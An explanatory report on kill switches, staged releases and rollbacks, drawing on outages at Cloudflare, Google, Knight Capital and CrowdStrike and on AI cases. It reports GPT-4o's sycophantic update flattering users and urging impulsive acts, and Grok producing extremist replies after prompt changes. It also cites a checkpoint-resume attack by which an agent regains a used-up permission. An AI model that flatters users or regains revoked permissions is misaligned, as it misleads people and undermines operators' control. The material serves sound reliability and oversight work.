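A circuit breaker works on one connection between programs instead of a whole release. Its states have confusing names, which Michael Nygard's *Release It!* takes from electrical wiring. In the passage Romain quotes, "closed" is the normal state, in which calls go through, as current flows through a closed circuit. An open breaker blocks calls, and a half-open one allows a trial.

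Suppose the refund agent looks up parcels in a courier's system, through a breaker that opens after five failures in a row and then waits 60 seconds:

| Time | Event | Failures in a row | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | A lookup succeeds | 0 | Closed |
| 14:00:25 | The fifth lookup in a row times out | 5 | Open |
| 14:00:30 | The breaker rejects a lookup without calling the courier | 5 | Open |
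| 14:01:25 | The wait ends | 5 | Half-open |
| 14:01:27 | A trial lookup times out | 6 | Open |
| 14:02:27 | The second wait ends | 6 | Half-open |
| 14:02:30 | A trial lookup succeeds | 0 | Closed |

This breaker would never open if every second lookup failed, because each success resets the failure count. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* instead counts failures within a set period. *Circuit Breaker* suggests opening the breaker at a set failure rate, such as 50%, or using different thresholds for different errors, such as ten for timeouts but three for failed connections. It also recommends recording every change of state and letting staff open or reset the breaker by hand. The agent needs a fallback when the breaker rejects a call, such as telling the customer that tracking is unavailable.

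Wrong refunds don't register as failures, so a circuit breaker meant to stop them would have to count refunds instead. It should stay open until a person has looked at the refunds. If it opened after ten refunds in an hour and then allowed a trial refund, a refund to a fraudster would succeed and close it again. A careful fraudster could also take nine refunds an hour, worth 360 euros, without opening it.

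### Cloudflare's gradual settings

The control plane that makes flags and emergency switches take effect quickly can also spread a mistake everywhere at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published after two large outages, explains how this happened. Cloudflare released new software first to employees, then to free customers, then to growing shares of everyone else, but changes to settings skipped these stages and reached 90% of servers within seconds.

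Cloudflare completed the programme in 2026. The programme's main product is Snapstone, an internal system that bundles a settings change into a package, releases it in steps while monitoring the network, and automatically restores the old settings if something goes wrong. A package can hold anything from a data file to a single flag.

Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of its services for different groups of customers. Workers, which runs customers' own programs, has one copy only for free customers, who get each change first. The release process ran more than 50 times in one week, so releasing in stages needn't be slow. However, free customers aren't a random sample, so an AI company that copied this approach might learn little about long agent tasks if mostly paying customers run them.

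Programs also need a rule for what to do when they can't read valid settings. A program that fails stale keeps the last settings that worked. One that fails open lets traffic through unchecked, and one that fails closed blocks it. Cloudflare now prefers to keep the last good settings, and chooses between failing open and failing closed case by case. Its bot detector, for example, fails open, since weaker protection is better than unreachable websites.

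An AI company would have to decide separately how each part of its service should fail. If a safety classifier breaks, failing open means unfiltered answers and failing closed means no answers at all. Going back to last week's classifier is better than either, unless that version is the faulty one. The refund tool should fail closed. Keeping its last good setting would be risky, because a server that lost contact with the control plane just before staff turned refunds off could keep paying them. One solution is to make the permission to pay expire every few minutes unless the control plane renews it.

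Engineers also need to be able to reach the controls. Cloudflare's staff use its own security products to log in to their tools, so a network-wide outage could lock them out. The company built backup access for 18 key services, and on April 7, 2026 more than 200 staff practised using it in a drill. Walcer and colleagues describe what can happen without practice. During a 2016 YouTube outage, engineers tried a risky way to reduce the load and caused further failures.

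The programme caused an outage of its own. On February 20, 2026, engineers released a clean-up task meant to remove only the blocks of internet addresses that customers wanted to withdraw. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a badly formed query returned the complete list, and the task started deleting everything on it. Because it worked through the list gradually, it had withdrawn only about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those customers had brought to Cloudflare, when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. The last customers were back online more than four hours after that, because the task had also deleted some of the settings that connected the addresses to services.

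Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes the irony that work to improve reliability contributed to the failure. A gap in Cloudflare's testing is more instructive for agents. The company had tested removals requested by customers, but not removals a program makes without being asked. Tuber and Trumic propose a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much at once. The same breaker would suit an agent with permission to delete files.

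### Faults that look like success

Many of an agent's actions, such as spending money, sending emails and refusing requests, are as easy to count as server errors. A canary release that tracked the number of refunds would probably have caught Tuesday's problem within an hour.

The usual measures of a canary release can miss flattery and bad advice. A flattering answer arrives on time and without an error, and the user may rate it highly, so the worse version can look better. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o reached the public in 2025 before the company withdrew it. Someone has to read the answers to detect this kind of fault in a canary.

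Suppose a new version raises the share of flattering answers from 5% to 8%. To detect the change by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm), reviewers would need to judge about 1,050 answers from each version, which would take about 105 hours at three minutes per answer. A second model could do the first reading in minutes, but people would have to check that it recognises flattery, and it might share the first model's tendency to favour it.

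Some harms don't show in the answer. A reviewer may find medical or financial advice plausible, and only the customer discovers weeks later that it was wrong. An agent's behaviour can also drift as its memory fills up, which a one-day canary would miss however many answers people read. Borrowing from Gandalf's 30-day check, the AI company could leave a few percent of its customers on the old version for a month after the full release, so that it still has a control group when slow faults appear. Those customers would have to wait for the improvements, and the company would have to keep the old version running.

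## Why do kill switches and software rollbacks fail?

Kill switches and rollback systems are software too, and engineers mostly use them when something else has already gone wrong. In several large outages, the switch or rollback was slow, couldn't reach the machines that needed it, or did much of the damage itself. The operators, and in one case a regulator, have published detailed accounts of these outages. No AI model misbehaved in them, but AI services depend on the same kinds of systems, and two of the outages were at OpenAI.

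### An untested path at Cloudflare

On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare's engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall inspects requests before they reach a customer's site, and the engineers were increasing how much of each request it holds in memory, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. While releasing this change gradually, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool that day and it didn't affect customers, so they turned it off with a kill switch, which used a settings system that reaches every server within seconds.

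Cloudflare (2025) published this timeline the same day:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change goes out, and websites begin to fail |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts fire, and engineers declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

For 25 minutes, visitors to the affected sites got an error page. Those sites account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

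The fault was in how the firewall handles its rules. Every rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs a second list of rules, and the test rules were in a list of this kind. The program normally deals with an "execute" rule in two steps. First it runs the second list and creates an object, also called "execute", which records where to find the results. Later it goes back and uses that object to collect them. In simplified form, the second step is:

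if result.action is "execute":
    result.execute.results = all_results[result.execute.index]

The kill switch made the program skip the first step, as intended, so the object was never created. But the rule's action was still "execute", so the program went on to the second step and tried to read from the missing object. That is an error in Lua, the language of this code, so the server returned an error page instead of the website. One extra condition to check that the object existed would have prevented the outage.

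The mistake had been in the code for years. Engineers had used the kill switch in earlier incidents and followed their written procedure this time, but they had never before applied the switch to an "execute" rule. Customers on a newer version of the software, written in a language that prevents this type of error, were unaffected.

The switch did stop the test rules, but code that was still running failed because it needed something from the part that had been turned off. The refund agent could fail the same way. If the program that files each finished conversation requires a refund result, turning off refunds might crash that program and stop the agent from answering any mail.

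### Google's red button

Google Cloud, which rents out computing to other companies, uses a program called Service Control to check that each request comes from an authorised customer who is within quota. On May 29, 2025, Google added new quota checks to this program and released the code region by region. The release did not test the new code, because nobody made the particular kind of policy change that would cause it to run. The engineers had included a "red button" to turn the new checks off, but no feature flag to turn them on gradually.

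*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer notice from the ticketing company Ventrata, reproduces Google's full report on the incident. At about 10:45 Pacific time on June 12, someone added a policy with unintended blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, restarted, read them again and crashed again.

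Google's engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. Although the red button already existed, it wasn't ready to use until about 25 minutes after the incident began, and it didn't reach every region until about minute 40.

Smaller regions then began to recover, but in some of the larger ones the copies of Service Control all restarted together and overloaded the database they read from. The usual precaution is randomised exponential backoff, in which each copy waits a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure. For example, spreading the starts of 6,000 copies randomly over a minute reduces the load on the database from 6,000 requests in one second to about 100 a second. Service Control didn't have this precaution, so engineers had to limit how many copies started at once and send some of the traffic to other databases.

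Full recovery in the largest affected region, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Every other region had recovered by 12:48, about two hours after the start, according to Google's preliminary statement, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) copies. Most of the outage therefore came after the red button had taken effect. An AI company that stopped a busy model for an hour could face the same problem when it turned the model back on, since thousands of waiting agents might all retry at once.

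### Controls that fail along with the service

Cloudflare had a longer outage on November 18, 2025, two and a half weeks before the one in December. A change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate entries. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the query produced a settings file for the company's bot detector. The file normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic. With the duplicates, it exceeded the software's limit of 200, and servers that loaded it failed.

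The fix was to restore an earlier copy of the file. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, but the old file wasn't in place everywhere until 14:30. The system generated a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of them were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. They didn't start restoring the file until 13:37, and they first had to stop the system from producing new ones, because a bad file could have replaced the good one within minutes.

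Many customers couldn't respond either, because logging in to Cloudflare's dashboard required a check that they were human, and Cloudflare's own software for that check was down. After the fix, so many people tried to log in that the dashboard became unreliable again from 14:40 to about 15:30. Prince's list of improvements includes more global kill switches, but 17 days later an existing one took down part of the network.

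On December 11, 2024, new monitoring software overwhelmed OpenAI's Kubernetes control plane, the system that decides which programs run on which machines, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024). All of the company's services were down or badly degraded from 3:16 to 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) says the outage was hard to fix because engineers needed the control plane to make the repair, but it was too overloaded for them to reach. In another outage, OpenAI moved work away from the failing machines by hand, and an unresponsive control plane again made this harder.

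Neither failure involved a model's behavior. But if a model had been doing something dangerous on the afternoon of December 11, operators might also have been unable to use any kill switch that depended on the same control plane.

### Knight Capital's rollback

Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost $460 million on August 1, 2012, after a faulty software release. An attempted rollback made the problem worse. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

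The faulty program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

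In July 2012 Knight replaced Power Peg with code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg, so a "yes" now marked an order as belonging to the new programme. Starting on July 27, the company installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked. As with Google's quota checks, the staged release revealed no problem, because the exchange's programme didn't begin until August 1.

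Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". They weren't formal alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which kept buying and selling long after it had filled the customers' orders.

Staff tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt, they rolled back the seven servers that were working properly to the old code, which had run for years without trouble. But incoming orders still carried the flag, which triggered Power Peg in the old code, so those seven servers began running it too, as the eighth already was.

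In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades at Knight. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of those minutes. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

Rolling back first and investigating afterwards, as Hilton advises, is usually right. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* calls rollback probably the most common remedy that works for many kinds of outage. But a rollback works only if the old version is safe under current conditions. When Knight restored its old code, the flag kept its new meaning, and this combination had never run before.

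The same thing could happen with a shop's refund agent. Suppose the new version reads a refund limit of 0 as "ask a person first", while the old version reads it as "no limit". If the staff restore the old version and leave the limit at 0, the agent will approve refunds of any amount.

Knight could have disconnected the whole program from the market without having to work out which version was safe. The SEC faulted the firm for having no clear guidance on when its staff should do that.

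### CrowdStrike's broken machines

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. On Windows, it runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the entire machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends these computers small files that describe new methods of attack.

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a mistake in it. The file required the company's software to examine 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. As CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, the attempt to read the missing value crashed Windows. Earlier files had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st position, so the software had never needed to read that value. The company's tests also used a wildcard there, so they missed the problem.

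CrowdStrike restored the good version at 05:27, after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). This protected computers that came online later. It didn't help many of the computers that had already crashed, because the software starts early in Windows startup and they could crash again before downloading the good file. Business in Words' *Revised statement on Falcon content* (2024), a copy of CrowdStrike's notice to customers, gives a separate workaround for machines that couldn't stay online long enough to download it.

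Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed. The rollback succeeded on CrowdStrike's servers on July 19, but the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike did not return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29.

Cautious customers could choose to run either of the two previous versions of CrowdStrike's main software. This choice didn't apply to the small files, which also skipped the staged release used for the main software. The company has since begun releasing the files in stages and letting customers decide when to install them.

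An AI company that runs its model in its own data centre can usually reach the machines. It has less control over an agent that customers install on their laptops, or a robot that carries its own copy of the model. These systems would be safer if they kept the last working version on the device and returned to it automatically after a few failed starts.

### Old code and new data

A more ordinary obstacle to rollback is that the old version may be unable to read data the new one has written. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports that changes of protocol, meaning the way programs store or exchange data, were the most common reason Amazon found for being unable to roll back. For example, an old version can't read files that a new one has compressed.

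The problem can start before anyone rolls back, because a large service replaces its software a few machines at a time. During the update, the old and new versions read each other's data.

Amazon's solution is to split the change in two, much like the intermediate release that Hilton recommends. AWS gives the example of a service that stores its data in XML, a text format, and wants to move to another format, JSON:

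| Version | Can read | Writes | Can engineers return to the version before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | XML | XML | |
| 2 ("Prepare") | XML and JSON | XML | Yes, since all the data is still XML |
| 3 ("Activate") | XML and JSON | JSON | Yes, since version 2 can read both |

Each step can be reversed on its own, but once version 3 has written any data, engineers can't go back to version 1, because it can't read that data. Amazon therefore usually waits a few days after the first step, until engineers are confident that they won't need version 1 again. Engineers also have to keep the ability to read XML until they have converted every old file.

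The method works only if version 2 is on every machine before version 3 goes out. Knight's failure began with an update that missed one machine. Some installation tools report success once a minimum number of machines are running properly, so AWS recommends checking every machine.

Besides stored files, signals between servers running different versions can cause failures. Suppose two servers signal each other every five seconds to show that they are running, and each closes the connection if no signal arrives in time. A programmer changes the interval to ten seconds. Servers with the new version now signal too rarely for servers with the old one, which cut them off, both while the release is spreading and during a rollback. A reviewer could easily miss the danger because the programmer changed only one number.

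For this reason, Amazon tests rollbacks as well as upgrades. Engineers install the new version on half of the machines in a test system, then on all of them, and then go back in the same stages, with realistic traffic running throughout. In one case, the test system had only one server for each service, so the old and new versions never ran together and the test missed a fault that later caused errors in production.

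### How often engineers roll back

These failures are famous partly because they were so bad, and most rollbacks never make the news. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of normal practice. It classifies severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 by what brought each one under control.

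Engineers ended 15.2% of the incidents with a rollback, restoring earlier software in 8.9% and earlier settings in 6.3%. They ended another 7.6% by adding or disabling a feature. Improvised fixes were more common, at 22.4%, and 19.7% of the incidents cleared up without intervention. Some of the improvised fixes were also partial shutdowns. Engineers blocked a malicious user who had found a way around a size limit in one incident, and slowed down a customer whose requests were overloading the service in another. Rollbacks could also be partial. One restored an earlier version of the software that runs the models, but only for users in certain regions.

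Code bugs and faulty settings together caused 46% of the incidents, so engineers rolled back at most a third of the incidents with these causes. Some bugs are presumably so old that every recent version contains them, as at Cloudflare in December. Rollback also can't fix problems caused by a worn-out processor or a customer's misuse of the service.

Chen and colleagues assign each incident to one remedy, so a rollback that failed before engineers repaired the code doesn't appear. There seems to be no good published figure for how often rollbacks fail. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a small study of how teams respond to incidents, includes interviews and reports on five incidents that teams resolved partly by rolling back, and one in which they regretted not rolling back. The study also calls rollback a "blunt tool", since it may remove much more than the defect.

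Engineers who run cloud services often look for something quicker than repairing the code. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu et al., 2019) reports that engineers ended 56% of incidents caused by software bugs without correcting the bug.

Microsoft took an average of 1.12 units of time to fix an incident in its AI services, compared with 0.65 for its other cloud services (the company doesn't disclose how long a unit is). A rollback can't start until someone notices the fault, and people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. This is likely one reason the AI incidents took longer to fix.

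Detection may have improved since the earlier study. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 severe incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025, about 74% of which were detected automatically. About 28% of the incidents needed an urgent code fix, and engineers dealt with many of the others by redirecting traffic or adding machines. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because these incidents were mostly server errors and timeouts, which monitors detect easily. In the earlier study, 14.5% of incidents involved bad output from a service that appeared to be running normally, and users often had to report those.

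A fault in Google's safety filter on February 27, 2026 was probably more typical than any of the disasters. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a change to the filter's settings overloaded it and caused errors for customers of every Gemini model on its cloud platform. Monitors alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and the engineers restored the old settings and added capacity. This returned the service to normal, but it took 1 hour and 41 minutes from the alert, even though the bad change was known.

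### Speed against gradual spread

Cloudflare's December outage suggests that using a kill switch regularly isn't enough unless that use covers each kind of thing the switch might turn off. The shop should practise turning off refunds, memory and helpers separately, first in a test system and then during a quiet hour. It should also practise turning them back on under a realistic load, because Google and Cloudflare both had further trouble at that point.

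Rollbacks need similar preparation. In its advice on AI agents, AWS recommends recording the last configuration known to work, which may not be the most recent one, and automating the rollback so that it takes no more than five minutes, compared with the 40 minutes Google's red button took.

Operators also need a way to reach the controls when the service is down, such as the backup access that Cloudflare has since built. The shop could arrange to revoke the agent's key directly with the payment company, so that it could still stop the agent's payments if its own dashboard failed.

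Deciding how quickly an emergency change should spread is harder. Cloudflare, Google and CrowdStrike all released program code in stages but sent settings or data to everyone almost at once. All three had reasons for speed, since attackers change their methods quickly and Google's quotas have to agree around the world. The case for speed is even stronger for a switch meant to stop something harmful. But a fast channel spreads mistakes just as fast, and a mistake in an emergency switch is especially likely to go unnoticed until somebody needs the switch.

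The harm from a gradual shutdown depends on what is being shut down. If a shutdown spreads evenly over ten minutes, the average machine runs five minutes longer than it would with an instant one. At Knight's rate of loss, that delay would have cost about $50 million. At Cloudflare in December, it would have done no harm because the testing tool wasn't hurting anyone, yet the engineers used an emergency channel to turn it off.

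A short trial is often a reasonable compromise. Cloudflare's alerts fired within three minutes of the December change. If the change had gone to only 1% of servers for those three minutes, and the alerts had worked equally well, it would have broken about 0.3% of traffic instead of 28%. A small trial produces fewer errors to notice, and Surfing Complexity warns that a change spread over time is also harder to connect with its effects. Neither problem would have mattered much here if someone had measured the trial servers separately, because those servers would have been rejecting more than a quarter of their requests.

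Even a three-minute trial may be too long for the refund agent. A runaway agent could give away 2,000 euros a minute, so the trial could cost 6,000 euros, while the worst likely result of a faulty switch is that customers wait longer for an answer. The shop should therefore turn refunds off everywhere at once. An AI company switching off a model that hospitals use has much more to lose from a faulty switch, and should probably accept the delay unless the model is already doing serious harm.

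## What can rolling back an AI model or agent undo?

Suppose the shop's switches all work, and by Tuesday evening every server is running last week's version of the refund agent. The wrong refunds are still in strangers' bank accounts, and the agent's memory may still contain false purchase records. The AI company needs only a copy of the old model's weights to restore it, but the shop needs a backup from before the trouble began to restore the stored data. Getting the money back depends on banks and customers, who may not cooperate.

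### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of rolling back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score well. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users.

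The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

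OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery and no test measured it. OpenAI gave the trial users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision. The trial had much the same bias as the training, since both treated users' approval as a sign of quality.

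| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is behaving badly, and changes its system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts returning to the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | The rollback finishes, after about 24 hours |

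The new prompt reduced much of the harm before the rollback began. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the two prompts. The old one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, and Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote at the time that it had had unintended effects. OpenAI blamed training in its later report, and both may have contributed. The rollback took a day because OpenAI was trying to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

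The rollback restored GPT‑4o's earlier behaviour, but it couldn't undo what people had already done because of a bad answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first report on the incident, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one in a million of them had quit a job or stopped taking a medicine because the model encouraged it, that would be 500 people.

### Grok's old instructions

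Returning to an earlier model helps only if the fault is in the model. Late on July 7, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated code that prepares input for its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. The update added obsolete instructions, and the next day Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's replies on X, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

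xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three of them. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Grok tended to give extremist replies to extremist posts.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed instructions in the prompt rather than the underlying model. The remedy was to delete those instructions. If xAI is right about the cause, an older Grok model would probably have gone wrong too, because the same code would have given it the same instructions.

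Musk gave a different account in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces. He said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. The two accounts are compatible, since a prompt can only bring out what the weights can produce. But if Musk was right, another prompt could still trigger similar output after xAI deleted the added instructions.

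An operator who doesn't yet know which part is at fault should restore the whole configuration: weights, prompt, surrounding code, tools and settings. That is a good reason to record them together as one version, as AWS recommends for agents. If the AI company keeps the old weights and the shop keeps the old prompts, somebody also has to know which weights ran with which prompts.

### Users who depend on a version

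Another reversal that summer involved GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period, and users' existing conversations with those models reopened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) records the complaints that followed, including one from a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, role play and "emotional nuance", and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt this work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes another user who said the old model had helped with anxiety and depression.

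OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on August 8 to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 every paying user could select it. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is probably hundreds of thousands of people.

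Businesses depend on particular versions too. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations temporary access to some older models while they adapt their workflows and custom chatbots. This dependence makes it hard to withdraw an old model. It also makes rollback harder, because once customers have spent six months building on a new model, going back to the old one would disrupt their work again.

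Restoring a model also restores its weaknesses. Shortly before OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, it acknowledged in a post that Willison quotes that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company restored it anyway, and its users included people who were emotionally attached to it.

An emergency rollback also removes the repairs made to the model since the old version. Suppose an AI company trained its newest model to resist a trick that fraudsters use to extract refunds. If the company returns to the older model because of another fault, the trick works again, and by then more people may know it. Repairs outside the weights are easier to keep. For example, the company could run the old model with this week's safety classifier, though it should test the combination first.

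### Data that outlives the model

Everything the refund agent has stored remains after the AI company restores the old model. If the faulty version saved a note that a certain customer is always owed a refund, the old version will read the note and may act on it. If the faulty version changed the refund period on the shop's help page from one year to two, the old version will quote the longer period.

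A prompt written for the newer model may also work poorly with the older one. The shop may have shortened its prompt because the newer model checked order numbers without being told, and the older model might not check them unless the instruction is restored.

Data collected for training can carry a fault into a future model. While the April update was live, people gave thumbs-up ratings to flattering answers. If OpenAI had used those ratings to train its next model, the flattery could have come back after the rollback. To prevent this, a developer has to record which version produced each answer and leave the faulty version's answers out of the training data.

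*ChronoMem* (2026) proposes a version history for an agent's memory, like the one programmers use for code. The software saves a snapshot of the whole memory every time the agent writes to it, and a user can ask in ordinary language to restore an earlier snapshot. As with restoring any earlier copy, the agent loses the true entries made since then along with the false ones.

Removing only the bad entries requires better records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. It argues that the software has to record an action's links to stored data when the action happens, because nobody can reconstruct them reliably afterwards. With those links, the shop's staff could trace one false purchase record to the three refunds that relied on it.

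Restoring even a perfect backup can erase work that people have done since it was saved. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* on text files that an agent had edited and a person had then edited. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the person's work every time. A program that compared the versions and tried to remove only the agent's edit succeeded when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve.

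The database tests had a similar result. In one, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but also destroyed the added row. An automatic comparison with the backup would have shown a perfect restoration.

Deletions by coding agents are what people most want to undo, since these agents often have direct access to databases. Databases have a built-in command, ROLLBACK, that cancels unfinished changes. But when Waghmare and Sufi used a common database tool for agents, the tool made each change permanent before returning a result, so a later ROLLBACK could not cancel it. They could restore the old values only because their test program had saved them beforehand.

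*Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for safer agents, requires the system to save enough data before any destructive action to reverse it. Presumably, the agent also shouldn't be able to delete the saved copy. A nightly backup is a weaker protection, because if a shop loses its order table at 5 p.m., the backup won't include that day's orders.

### Checkpoints and repeated payments

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state partway through a task. It might contain only the text the model has processed so far, or the agent's files and running programs as well. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always roll back the text, by cutting off the end of it, whereas it can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. Trouble starts when the two no longer match:

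1. At 14:00 the shop's software saves a checkpoint.
2. At 14:01 the agent refunds 40 euros for the kettle.
3. At 14:02 the server crashes.
4. At 14:03 the software restores the agent from the checkpoint, which contains no trace of the refund.
5. At 14:04 the agent refunds another 40 euros.

Payment systems can usually reject a duplicate request if it has the same identifying number as the original. But a restored agent writes the request again from scratch and may give it a new number.

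*ACRFence* (2026) addresses this by keeping a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent. After a restoration, a small language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details such as timestamps and request numbers. If a payment has the same amount and recipient as a logged one, the software returns the old result without paying again. If the recipient is different, it blocks the payment until someone confirms that this is a new branch of the task. The comparison is probably the weak point, since it relies on a language model to identify which differences matter.

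Restoring an agent can also restore permissions it no longer has. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a study of how agent software saves and resumes work, describes an attack in which an agent regains a permission it has already used up. Restoring a checkpoint could also undo a partial shutdown by accident. If staff turn off refunds at 14:05 and then restore a checkpoint from 14:00, the agent may get its refund tool back. The shop can avoid this by checking the current setting before every payment and never storing permissions in the checkpoint.

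A restored agent may make the same mistake again because it has no record of the first attempt. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's text and working environment together, but carries over notes on what went wrong.

### Sagas

Databases have an old method for handling tasks that are too long to cancel as a unit. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) traces it to a 1987 proposal by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, who called such a task a saga. A saga is a series of steps T₁, T₂, … Tₙ, and each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ back to C₁.

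Suppose the customer with the broken kettle wants a different model that costs 10 euros less:

| Step | What the agent does | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserves the new kettle | Release it |
| 2 | Books a courier | Cancel the booking, for a fee of 3 euros |
| 3 | Refunds the 10-euro difference | Charge the customer 10 euros |
| 4 | Emails a confirmation | None, though the shop can send a correction |

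If the refund fails at step 3, the software cancels the courier and then releases the kettle. The reverse order matters because otherwise another customer could buy the kettle while the courier still had an order to deliver it. The shop still loses 3 euros, so compensation doesn't quite restore the original state. The software sends the email last, after every other step has succeeded, because it can't retract an email.

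Other people can see the effects of a saga before it finishes. For a few seconds the shop's website might show the kettle as sold out, and someone might buy one elsewhere. This problem is worse when several agents work at once. Tallam points out that compensating for one agent's actions may require coordination with the others, for instance if a second agent has already promised the kettle to somebody. Tallam considers rollback the part of the proposed architecture that existing software is furthest from supporting.

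A saga would not have stopped Tuesday's wrong refunds, because it runs its compensating actions only when a step fails, and all of those payments succeeded. Once staff had identified the wrong refunds, software could still have used the list of compensating actions to try to reverse them, but by then a fraudster might have emptied the account.

### Research on undo for AI agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed GoEX, a system that lets an agent act first and a person check the result afterwards. They argue that results are often easier to judge than the code or commands that produce them. Checking afterwards is safe only if the person can undo a bad result or knows in advance how bad it could be.

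When an agent proposes a call to an online service, GoEX checks a table for a call that would undo it. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and the system records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong the first time. Developers who can't accept this can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions it lists. Choosing the right undo call can be difficult. Undoing one sent Slack message, for example, requires deleting only that message, and a general "delete messages" command might delete more.

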